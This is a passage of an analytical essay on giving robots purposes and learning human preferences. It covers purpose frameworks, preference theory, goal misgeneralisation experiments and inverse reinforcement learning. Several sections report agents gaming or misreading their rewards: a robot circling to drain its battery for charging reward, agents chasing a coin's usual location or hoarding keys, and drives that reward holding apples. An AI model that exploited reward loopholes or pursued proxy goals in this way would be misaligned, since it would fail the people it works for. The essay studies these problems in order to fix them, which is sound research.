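The robot might also find the weights itself. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, tried this with a Baxter robot that assembled blocks. It had drives for finished parts, a supervisor's gesture of approval and enough light for its cameras. All three weights started at 0.5. Every 500 time steps the robot could try new weights, and it kept them if they improved its overall performance. Halfway through the 40 trials, the task changed so that the robot also had to show each part to the supervisor, and the weights adapted.

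Romero and colleagues concluded that only the order of the weights mattered, not their size. That doesn't hold in the battery example, where visiting has the higher priority both before and after the user's correction, probably because their drives were either satisfied or not, whereas the value of charging rises by degrees. Their method also needs a measure of overall performance, so a designer still has to decide what counts as good performance.

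The example has another weakness. In one description of the energy need, contact with the charger is worth more the emptier the battery is. This is a reasonable way to make a robot return to the charger when its battery is low. But a robot that learns to maximise its total reward over time could gain by driving in circles to drain the battery before recharging. The rule that gave a point for each rotten peach failed in the same way.

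### Testing the definitions

The following objections come from applying the definitions to the bench and the battery, not from the framework's authors.

A purpose includes every encoding with non-zero utility. The paper allows negative utilities so that a robot can have things to avoid. But if a night visit that wakes people up has a utility of −1, it belongs to the purpose, and so to the goal. Its pseudo-reward is then 1, the same as for a welcome visit at noon. Elsewhere the paper describes goals as "desirable subsets" of observations, which can't be right for a set that includes waking people up.

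This is easy to repair. One fix is to use a graded reward equal to the utility, as the battery example does, so that the night visit would earn −1. Another is to restrict goals to encodings with positive utility and keep a separate list of what to avoid. But an engineer who implements the formulas as printed could train a robot to seek out what its user wanted it to avoid.

The same definition weakens triangular alignment, which compares sets of states and ignores how much each state is worth. Suppose the shopkeeper assigns a utility of 10 to a bench of sound fruit, 4 to an empty bench and −5 to a mouldy one. A robot that assigns them −10, −4 and 5 has non-zero utilities for the same benches. Its state-goals therefore coincide with hers and it counts as aligned, although its preferences are the reverse of hers. Counting only positive utilities would exclude this robot, but not one that assigns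 4 to the sound fruit and 10 to the empty bench, and would therefore throw all the fruit away.

This problem affects needs, whose utilities designers write by hand, but not missions, because the alignment function copies the human's utilities along with the set. Triangular alignment would be a better test if it also required the robot to rank the states as the human does.

The framework also needs a utility of zero to mean "this doesn't matter to me". In standard decision theory the zero point is arbitrary, because choices between lotteries don't determine it. The customer's scale for fruit could just as well run from 1 to 5, and then nothing would have a utility of zero and every encoding would belong to her purpose.

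A larger difficulty is that the framework assumes the alignment function instead of deriving it. Given the function, the mission can be derived in one line. But nobody can inspect the shopkeeper's encodings, so finding the function is most of the original problem, and the three strategies for getting a purpose into the robot are ways of guessing that function.

In some cases no correct alignment function exists. If the robot's encodings record only colour, a rotten brown peach and a good brown medlar get the same encoding. The function has to translate that encoding into a single human one, so the robot will either bin good medlars or keep rotten peaches. More examples from the shopkeeper won't help until someone gives the robot a way to tell the fruits apart. An engineer can therefore check, before any training, whether the robot's encodings separate everything that the purpose separates.

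Perfect alignment can also leave people worse off than they expect, because state-goals depend on what the person and the robot can each observe. Neither the shopkeeper nor the camera can see salmonella on a melon, so a contaminated bench belongs to both state-goals, and the two match. The robot arranges a bench that she would approve of by sight, but she also wants the melons to be safe. A designer could give the robot better sensors, but its state-goals would then no longer match hers, and the definition would count the improvement as a loss of alignment.

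Finally, the framework sets aside goals of maintaining a state, although its standard example of a need is to keep a battery charged. Reaching a set of states is a different task from staying in it. If training ends each time the robot reaches its goal, it may learn to clear the bench at nine and do nothing when a peach spoils at noon, even though the shopkeeper specified "at opening time and every hour after that". Rewarding the robot at every step for being in the goal would cover many such cases, but not the rule about using the same sink twice, unless the robot's encodings include a memory.

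### Practising with the right objects

The framework came out of PILLAR-Robots, a European project that aims to build robots for food production, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. The project had started real-world tests by March 2025, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Two experiments by members of the group show what happens when engineers turn a purpose into working code in simpler settings.

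*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested whether a purpose helps a robot to practise the right things. The robot was a simulated arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user told it to "learn to manipulate blue objects" or gave the same instruction for green ones. Software converted the speech to text, an object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked out the objects relevant to the purpose.

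The arm then practised without any information about the tasks it would face. It started each time near a relevant object and received reward from three equally weighted sources. The first was novelty, measured by how much several models' predictions of what would happen next differed. The second gave a point when the gripper was within 15 centimetres of the object, and the third gave a point when the object was at least 5 centimetres above its starting height.

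Afterwards the researchers gave it 24 goals, each as a picture. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight involved pushing one, and eight involved putting one in a box. They compared it with LEXA, an existing system that explores whatever is new, and with their own reconstruction of ALAN, which looks for actions that change its surroundings.

The arm did clearly better than both on goals that involved the cube in its purpose. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other systems had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals with the other cube, and all the systems performed similarly on postures. A robot with limited time to practise has to give something up, so in the fruit shop, a robot told to learn about fruit might be clumsy with the crate in front of it.

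The size of the gains is uncertain because each version had only three training runs, except LEXA, which had nine. The experiment also changed two things at once, the purpose and a reward for lifting that the designers had written by hand. Neither comparison system earned points for lifting, which is most of what it takes to put a cube in a box. Testing an arm rewarded for lifting any of the three cubes would have separated the effect of the purpose from the effect of the hand-written reward.

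The purpose did little more than specify which objects to manipulate. "Manipulate blue objects" covers both putting a cube in a box and knocking it off the table, and the language model only had to match a colour. Such a purpose suits a user who wants a broadly skilled robot and will give it exact goals later, but it doesn't test whether the robot can infer from it what states the user would want.

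### From a vague request to a formula

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) turn what a user says into *drives* that guide a robot. Each drive is a number that measures how far the robot is from satisfying a need or a mission, and it reaches zero when the robot has nothing left to do for that purpose. Three language models work in sequence. The first asks the user questions and rewrites the request, the second splits it into missions and weights each one, and the third writes a drive for each mission as a line of code. The robot also has a built-in need for alignment, which makes it keep asking questions until the user confirms that it has understood.

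The researchers chose three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each task they wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and prepared three pictures of the intended result. They ran the 45 requests with and without a picture, and with and without dialogue. They then used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare each rewritten request with an ideal description they had written by hand.

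The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical in meaning. Pictures alone improved the rewritten requests, but not enough to make them reliable. Dialogue raised the scores to a consistently high level on all three tasks. Adding a picture to the dialogue made little further difference to the scores, but it saved time by reducing the average number of rounds from 4.5 to 3. Some conversations without a picture took 11 rounds.

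Like the simulated shoppers of Saracay and her co-authors, the users in this test had a fixed target from the start, so it provides little evidence about people who are still making up their minds. The similarity measure is also too coarse for robots. "Put the red apple on the right" and "put the red apple on the left" share nearly all their words and would probably score as close in meaning, but a robot that confused them would put the apple on the wrong side.

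The problem with the ideal descriptions is that they are too specific. In the apple example, the robot should grasp the red apple, put it where its *x*-position is greater than 0.5, and then put the green one where *x* is less than 0.5. This goal only works for one particular table. In the framework, a purpose is supposed to carry over to a kitchen with three colours of apple and no coordinates, but the dialogue replaces the purpose with precise instructions and leaves the robot no record of what they were for.

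An expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. Missions were valid much more often after dialogue than without it. The drives for sorting cylinders were nearly all valid, but those for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute these failures to the requests, which remained ambiguous even after the dialogue because stacking takes more words to describe.

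An earlier test of the system, reported by Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues in *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*, gave the opposite result. Stacking was the best of the three tasks, with 94.3% of drives valid, and sorting cylinders was the worst, with 76.2%. The results may differ partly because of how failures were counted, if the later test counted a request as failed when any of its drives was wrong. If a stacking task needs six drives and each has a 94.3% chance of being valid, all six will be valid only about 70% of the time. But this can't explain why sorting cylinders went from worst to best. With 15 requests per task and one expert, the results don't show which kinds of task are hard.

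The researchers also tried the complete system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot learned to reach the goal in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. It needed far less trial and error than one would expect from a robot that only looked for novelty.

### A means written as an end

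The published drives for the apple task contain a fault that this kind of test is unlikely to reveal. There are four missions, with weights that rise from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Mission | Weight | The drive is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | the gripper is closed on an object and is at the red apple's position |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | the red apple's *x*-position is at least 0.5 |
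| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | the gripper is closed on an object and is at the green apple's position |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | the green apple's *x*-position is at most 0.5 |

The drive for holding the red apple is

|*gripper* − 1| + |*x*_robot − *x*_red| + |*y*_robot − *y*_red|,

where *gripper* is 1 when the robot is holding something and 0 when it isn't. As soon as the robot puts the apple down, this drive rises from 0 to 1. It stays unsatisfied for as long as the apple is where the user wanted it.

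The code treats holding an apple as an end alongside the other three, though nobody asked for it and it is only a means to moving the apple. Suppose the robot adds up the weighted drives, as the framework does with utilities. It has put the red apple on the right and is holding the green one over the left side of the table, with its hand a distance *D* from the red apple. Only the drive for holding the red apple is still above zero, and the total is 0.2 × *D*. If the robot lets go of the green apple, both drives for holding rise by 1, and the total becomes 0.2 × *D* + 0.8. By its own measure, the robot therefore does better if it keeps holding the green apple than if it finishes the job.

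Rewarding a means helps a learning robot by giving it something to aim at early on. In the earlier test, the robot began by trying actions at random and collected partial rewards for getting closer. It learned to put a cylinder in a basket in about ten repetitions and succeeded at least 99% of the time, although one of its drives was for having the cylinder in its hand. But the researchers counted the steps until the robot achieved the purpose, so their figures don't show whether it would have picked the cylinder up again afterwards. A robot that works in a shop all day could do so, because there is no end of a trial to stop it.

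The weights raise a similar problem. They increase because the language model was instructed to give later steps more weight, so that the robot would follow the right order. But in the framework, a priority expresses how much a purpose matters. These weights therefore imply that having the green apple in place matters twice as much as having the red one in place, which no user said.

An engineer could fix the first fault by making the drive for holding an apple count only while that apple is in the wrong place, but someone has to notice the fault first. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues offer a partial method for finding bad drives. When a request was still ambiguous, repeated runs of the system often produced different drives, so disagreement between runs could prompt the robot to ask the user another question. When the description was clear, the runs produced essentially the same drives. The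 drives in the table came from the researchers' own ideal description of the apple task, so another run would probably have had the same fault.

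## Is a purpose more than a preference over abstract features?

The fruit robot translates its camera image into the shopkeeper's terms, then learns from a single number, the utility of the bench described in those terms. An economist could fairly object that the robot only has a preference about benches, and that calling this preference a purpose adds nothing.

### How a purpose reduces to a ranking

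Baldassarre and colleagues assign every observation the utility of its encoding, so in any one shop each view of the bench has a single utility. These utilities put the views in a complete and transitive order, and a robot can collect them as rewards. Conversely, any utility function over views of the bench defines a purpose if the "encoding" is the view itself. That purpose consists of the views with non-zero utility. Within one shop, purposes and utility functions can therefore express the same things.

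A second shop adds a constraint. The encoding and its utilities stay fixed, so two benches with the same encoding must get the same utility wherever they are. Separate rankings for each shop wouldn't have to meet this constraint. But a defender of preferences can accept it by saying that the shopkeeper prefers certain features, such as the absence of unsafe fruit, and ranks benches by those features. Economists have had theories of this kind since the 1960s.

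### Preferences built from properties

Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that people want goods for their characteristics. Suppose a mango supplies 10 units of taste and 2 of shelf life, and an apple supplies 4 and 10. A basket of two mangoes and three apples then supplies 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 32 units of taste and 2 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 34 of shelf life. The buyer chooses the affordable basket whose totals she likes best.

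Suppose a new fruit supplies 7 for taste and 6 for keeping. Two of them supply exactly what one mango and one apple do together, so a buyer who cares only about taste and keeping should swap the pair for two of the new fruit as soon as they cost less. We can predict this without having seen her choose the new fruit, which we couldn't do from a ranking of mangoes and apples alone.

Lancaster's buyer always cares about the same characteristics. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, let these vary. At any moment, only some properties of the options are *motivationally salient*, meaning that the person forms her preferences by them. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties, and it stays the same while salience changes. If *M* is the set of salient properties, then

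*x* is at least as good as *y* in state *M* if and only if {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has},

where ≥ is the weighing relation. In their example, the options are cakes and the weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. A person who thinks only about sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If an illness makes health the only salient property, her preference reverses, although her weighing relation hasn't changed.

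In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) extend the model to properties that depend on what else is available. Polite Pauline, a dinner guest, avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and otherwise takes the largest. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple. If someone else takes one of the apples first, both remaining fruits are the last of their kind, and she takes the banana. No ranking of the fruits themselves fits both choices, because an apple and the banana were available each time, but a ranking of property combinations can, with "small and polite" above "big but impolite".

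Another guest, Weak-willed William, behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners. His choices fit both the theory of salience and the theory of purposes, but the two theories differ on how a robot should choose for him. A robot that learned from his choices near the chocolate would conclude that politeness doesn't matter to him there, and would choose accordingly. But if being polite is one of his purposes, he still has that purpose when he smells chocolate and is failing to act on it.

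### Brown fruit and unsafe fruit

Preferences over properties apply to new situations, as purposes are supposed to, but the preference theorist still has to know which properties to carry over.

Suppose a shop sells only bananas, and every brown one is unsafe to eat and every yellow one is safe. If each of four bananas can end up on the bench or in the bin, there are 16 possible outcomes and 120 pairs of outcomes. "Remove brown fruit" and "remove fruit unsafe to eat" imply the same preference in all 120 pairs. Then the shop starts selling kiwis, which are brown even when they are good. Under the first instruction, every kiwi goes in the bin, while under the second, the good ones stay on the bench. So even a complete ranking of the banana outcomes can't show which instruction the shopkeeper meant.

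Dietrich and List allow for such cases by treating two properties as distinct even when they pick out the same options. In one of their examples, the candidates who are at least 50 years old may also be the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. A voter who always chooses them could be choosing them for their age or for their experience. Seeing whether the voter would also choose a 60-year-old who is new to politics would reveal which.

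Dietrich and List also propose using the properties that explain people's past choices to predict their choices in new situations. They prove that the prediction is accurate if the same properties, weighed the same way, also explain the new choices. The property "brown" explains every choice the shopkeeper made about bananas, but it doesn't explain the choices about kiwis. When several explanations fit, they suggest preferring one that uses few properties, or consulting other evidence, such as what people say. Counting properties doesn't help here because each explanation uses one, but the shopkeeper's stated purpose would be evidence of the second kind.

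So a purpose is a preference over features in which the features are part of the specification. It contains more than a ranking of outcomes in one setting, but no more than Lancaster or Dietrich and List would include in a full account of a person's preferences. Including the features can be a large advantage. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a purpose of not harming living beings might protect species that the robot's designer had never heard of. But the advantage depends on the robot understanding the words. For example, telling a robot to remove unsafe kiwis helps little if it has no idea which kiwis are safe.

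### Agents that learned the wrong feature

Machines trained by reward have to settle on some feature, and experiments on goal misgeneralisation show which ones they choose.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using modified video games. In one of them, CoinRun, the agent ignored a relocated coin and ran to the coin's usual place at the right-hand end of the level.

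Success rates alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins it could have collected, and its small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's two parts learned different things from the same reward, so even "it learned to go to the end" is too simple. The *critic*, which estimated future reward, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The *actor*, which chose moves, had learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there.

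The closest match to the kiwis is a maze in which the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour. Unlike in CoinRun, the training reward doesn't settle which choice was right, because neither object is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call this misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines, and to settle that, someone would have to say what the yellow line was for.

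In a fourth experiment, the agent came to treat a means as an end. It earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key let it open more chests. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level were enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent looking for cheese kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. The amount of variety needed doesn't seem to be fixed.

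Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few informative cases may not be enough. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so it may stop at one that is nearly as good. Suppose one bench in a hundred has kiwis on it, and a robot that hates brown fruit scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else, for an average of 0.99. If the tolerance is 0.01, meaning that training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this robot. They prove more generally that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of informative cases is no larger than the tolerance. In two of their three simulated environments, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were informative, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

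Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and its own. The brown-hating robot has a regret of 0 on banana benches and 1 on kiwi benches, so an automatic opponent that selects levels with high regret will keep giving it kiwis. The best version of this method produced the right behaviour at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible only in simple mazes. One of the regret methods did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible score from past scores.

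The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state and acknowledge may not hold in practice. For the fruit robot, the reward must already give points for leaving sound kiwis alone. If the engineer had thought only about bananas and written a reward for removing brown fruit, binning kiwis would produce no regret, and training on high-regret cases would never correct it.

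### Describing outcomes more finely

A preference theorist can reply that the kiwi example depends on a ranking that leaves out kiwis. If the shopkeeper ranks whole worlds, including those with kiwis in them, the two instructions produce different rankings. The same move handled Sen's polite boy by counting his politeness as part of the outcome. Philosophers call the general strategy *consequentialising*. They start with a moral theory's verdicts and construct a ranking on which the acts the theory permits always have the best available outcomes. The philosopher Campbell Brown has argued that this can't be done for every theory. For example, no ranking fits a theory on which every option in some dilemma is wrong, because at least one of finitely many ranked options has to be the best.

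The reply mostly succeeds as a claim about what rankings can express, but it has two drawbacks. The first, as with the polite boy, is that a fine enough description fits any behaviour. Dietrich and List show this by replacing each option with a pair of the option and the set it was chosen from. Someone who takes an apple from a basket of apple, banana and coconut, but a banana from a basket of apple and banana, has no consistent ranking of fruits. After the replacement, "apple from the basket of three" and "apple from the basket of two" are different options. Each new option occurs in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict. By contrast, a theory that uses only a short list of features can be proved wrong. If a customer judges fruit by three yes-or-no properties, her ranking can have at most 2³ = 8 levels, so she would refute the theory by consistently ranking nine fruits in strict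 order.

Theories based on reasons can have the same problem. Dietrich and List admit that their own theory also fits every possible choice if the modeller may use any property at all, including "being this option in this situation". With both theories, someone has to decide in advance what is relevant.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, "a bench without brown fruit" and "a bench without yellow fruit" are different outcomes only if colour gives someone a reason to care. The rule keeps the theory from becoming empty. But to apply it, one has to know which differences justify a preference before listing the outcomes, and that knowledge is most of what a purpose was meant to supply.

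The second problem is length, an objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raised to comparing entire futures. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe everything in the shop that might matter. They combine into 2²⁰ outcomes, a little over a million, and ranking them strictly takes at least 19 million comparisons. At one every ten seconds, the shopkeeper would need more than six years of nonstop work. If her purpose involves only two features, whether anything on the bench is unsafe and whether there is any safe fruit, she has four combinations to rank and needs at most five comparisons.

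She could answer only a well-chosen sample of the questions, but Edelman and colleagues respond that choosing the sample already requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for instance, one has to ask about choices between truth and kindness, or about keeping a promise under pressure, and only a person who already has the concept of integrity would know to ask these questions.

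A sensible preference theorist would use a short formula over well-chosen features rather than write out the full list. This is the right approach, and it differs from specifying a purpose in little but name. The formula's author has to choose between features such as "brown" and "unsafe", just as the author of a purpose does.

### What a purpose leaves out

Purposes also leave out things people want, and rankings are better at capturing some of them. The shopkeeper's purpose gave a utility of 1 to every bench with some safe fruit and nothing unsafe, so 40 sound peaches score no higher than one. A robot that throws out the mouldy peaches along with 39 good ones fulfils the purpose completely. Anyone who prefers more sound fruit to less would object, but that preference isn't in the specification. The designer can add it by giving fuller benches higher utilities, which amounts to putting a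 ranking inside the purpose.

A purpose also doesn't specify how much of other things to give up for it. In Lancaster's model, a buyer's utility function determines how much taste she would give up for food that keeps longer. "Keep safe fruit on the bench" implies no such rate between safety and money, so the robot can't use it to decide whether to throw away a crate of peaches because one might be bad. In the purpose framework, these trade-offs depend on priorities that someone has to set separately.

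Finally, the purpose covers only the features in its encoding. A full bench in a dry shop and a full bench in a flooded one have the same encoding, so the purpose does not distinguish between them. A ranking of whole worlds would put the dry shop first, whereas here flooding is left to other purposes or to the robot's safety rules.

Leaving some preferences unspecified is useful. The shopkeeper may have no settled rate of exchange between safety and money, and she would have to invent one to write a utility function. But the framework gives a zero both for questions she hasn't answered and for questions she is indifferent about, so it can't distinguish them. A robot should ask her about the first kind and can ignore the second.

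### When the concepts don't match

Naming the feature solves the kiwi problem only if the machine's model of the world has something that corresponds to the name. In the 1840s, many people believed that bad air from rotting matter caused disease. A shopkeeper then might tell a robot to remove any fruit that gives off bad air. The robot's model includes smells and bacteria, but no air that causes disease by itself. The robot will throw out durians and keep contaminated melons if it takes her to mean smells, and do the opposite if it takes her to mean the cause of disease.

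Peter de Blanc named this kind of problem an *ontological crisis* in 2011. If an agent's goal refers to the states of its model, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that model with a better one. As one repair, he considered matching the states of the two models by how they change when the agent acts, then transferring the old utilities to the new model.

The repair can preserve mistakes from the old model. Suppose the robot's first model has two kinds of peach, "fresh", which goes off after a few days, and "off", which stays off. A better model adds a third kind, which looks fine but carries salmonella. Left alone, this peach also goes off after a few days, so it behaves most like "fresh". The robot would therefore treat it as "fresh" and leave it on the bench, even though the new model includes the salmonella.

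In 2020, John Wentworth called a related difficulty the *pointers problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly. The shopkeeper wants her customers to stay healthy, including those she will never see again, and their health is a variable in her model of the world. To give a machine this goal, someone has to point to the matching variable in the machine's model, which may contain several candidates or none.

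Purposes are more vulnerable to this problem than rewards based on observations. A reward for camera images without brown patches keeps the same meaning however much the robot learns about what causes the images. That stability is not much of an advantage, though, because the reward ignores anything the camera doesn't record, such as customers falling ill at home.

A purpose can guide the robot in a way that a ranking of smells can't, if the shopkeeper can explain why she has it. She wanted to get rid of bad air because she thought it made people ill, and illness still exists in the robot's model. The robot can drop the mistaken concept and work towards preventing illness. This fails if her reason also refers to something that doesn't exist. If she wanted the fruit gone because it brought bad luck, the robot would have to ask what she wants given that it can find no such thing as luck, and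 she might not have an answer.

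## Can a machine learn the ends behind people's choices?

*Reward learning* means estimating a reward function from evidence such as people's choices and stated preferences. A shopkeeper may never explain why she wants rotten fruit off the bench, but a robot can watch what she throws out, or show her two recordings and ask which she prefers. This saves people from writing rewards by hand, which even specialists often do badly. But her choices reflect her means and her mistakes as well as her ends, and it is hard to distinguish the three using only her choices.

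### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, reverses this by finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Economists had been doing something similar since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have ended up with almost the same formulas.

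In a common version, an engineer lists features that might matter to a person, such as how far she walks or how long she spends in the sun, and the program gives each one a weight. It predicts how someone with those weights would behave and compares the prediction with what the person did. If the shopkeeper uses the shady side of the shop eight times a day and the program predicted five, it raises the weight on shade and tries again until its totals match the real ones. It allows for people's inconsistency by applying the noisy choice model to the long-run value of each action.

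The method works at scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

Other systems learn from comparisons. A person watches two short clips, *A* and *B*, and says which she prefers. If *R*(*A*) is the total reward in clip *A*, the usual assumption is that

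P(*A* chosen over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)])).

A person comparing two clips is assumed to pick the one with the higher total reward 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The machine searches for the rewards that make her recorded choices most probable. Developers have trained many language models this way, using written answers instead of clips.

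The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so some rewards with very different effects fit people's choices equally well. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until the bench is clear. Adding 2 points to every step turns that loss into a gain of one point per step. The totals for two clips of the same length rise by the same amount, so the formula predicts the same choices. But a robot trained on the second reward will never finish, because finishing stops the points. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this problem badly affected their experiments. Engineers often avoid it by making every task last equally long.

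### The wrong door

Observed behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a porter starts in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to the storeroom, where stacking crates is worth 2 to him, and the right door leads to the yard, where sweeping is worth 1. Going through a door is worth nothing in itself. He goes left and stacks crates.

He would do the same if going through the left door were worth 2, going through the right door were worth 1, and stacking and sweeping were worth nothing. The totals are identical, so nobody can tell from recordings of him in this building which reward is his. If someone swaps the two rooms, a robot with the first reward goes right and stacks crates. A robot with the second has learned to treat the left door, which is a means, as an end, so it still goes left and ends up in the yard.

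In general, one can pick any number *h* for each state and change the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* to

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[*h*(next state)] − *h*(*s*)

without changing the best behaviour. The robot receives *h* on its way into a state and gives it back on the way out. For the doors, *h* is 2 in the storeroom, 1 in the yard and 0 elsewhere, with γ equal to 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a change of this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves open the reward for anything the expert never does.

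One remedy for this ambiguity is to watch the same person in two environments. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers proved in 2021 that this is enough to recover the reward, up to a constant, if the environments work differently enough. A porter who went right after the rooms were swapped would show that he cared about the crates. Another remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, researchers assumed that a reader who gives up gets nothing further from the story. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still lead to wrong predictions when conditions change.

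Researchers trained two simulated four-legged "ants" from demonstrations, then disabled two legs on each. The ant whose reward still depended on how its old body moved failed completely. The other, whose learned reward had the effects of *h* removed as far as possible, found a new way to crawl. The method is guaranteed to work only when actions have predictable results and the reward depends on the state alone.

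### Separating aims from errors

So far, we have assumed that the porter knows what he is doing. The problem becomes much worse if he might be mistaken. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of her biases and limitations. A machine that has watched her long enough to predict everything she does still has to split her behaviour into these two parts.

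Any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. If the shopkeeper bins a bruised but edible peach, perhaps she wants perfect fruit, or perhaps she wants to waste nothing but is bad at judging bruises. More observation settled the question about the doors, but it won't settle this one, because a planner can include whatever mistakes she would make in each new environment.

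Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
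- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

The proof is that any program for a sensible pair can be run to produce her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. The absurd pairs therefore have programs only slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits her behaviour. By a similar argument, a sensible pair is about as simple as its reverse, in which she has the opposite wants and her planner reliably aims at the opposite of them. Both arguments assume a programming language in which these changes take little code.

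Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are numerous and oddly specific. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include all such details. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible account from its mirror image.

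People infer each other's aims all day and often agree, so the task isn't hopeless. But the result shows that they must be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine needs some too. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the mirror image. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that people make sensible use of limited attention would rule out more.

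It also helps to know either a person's aims or their beliefs already. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that each server wants to win the game. This let them explain poor choices about where to serve as the result of mistaken beliefs about what would work. But few activities have an aim as clear as tennis does, and researchers have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly.

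### How a means becomes an end

Even people who make no mistakes can mislead a machine that learns from comparisons. Under the usual formula, a person judges a clip by the rewards inside it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people also judge by what they expect to happen next. The shopkeeper will prefer a clip that ends with a mouldy peach in the robot's gripper to one where the peach is still on the bench, although she has no wish for the robot to hold mouldy peaches.

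Suppose she compares two clips, each a single step from the same starting point. If she judges the states they reach by their long-run value *V*, meaning how much better things will eventually go from there, then

P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*V*(first state) − *V*(second state)])).

The machine assumes instead that her choice depends on the rewards of the two states. To reproduce her choices, it must assign rewards that differ by exactly as much as the values do. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals long-run value plus a constant. Collecting more data therefore brings the machine closer to the wrong answer. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

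Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this can be disastrous, although one might expect it to be harmless or even useful because the robot would be rewarded for making progress. Their example is abstract, but it fits the peaches well.

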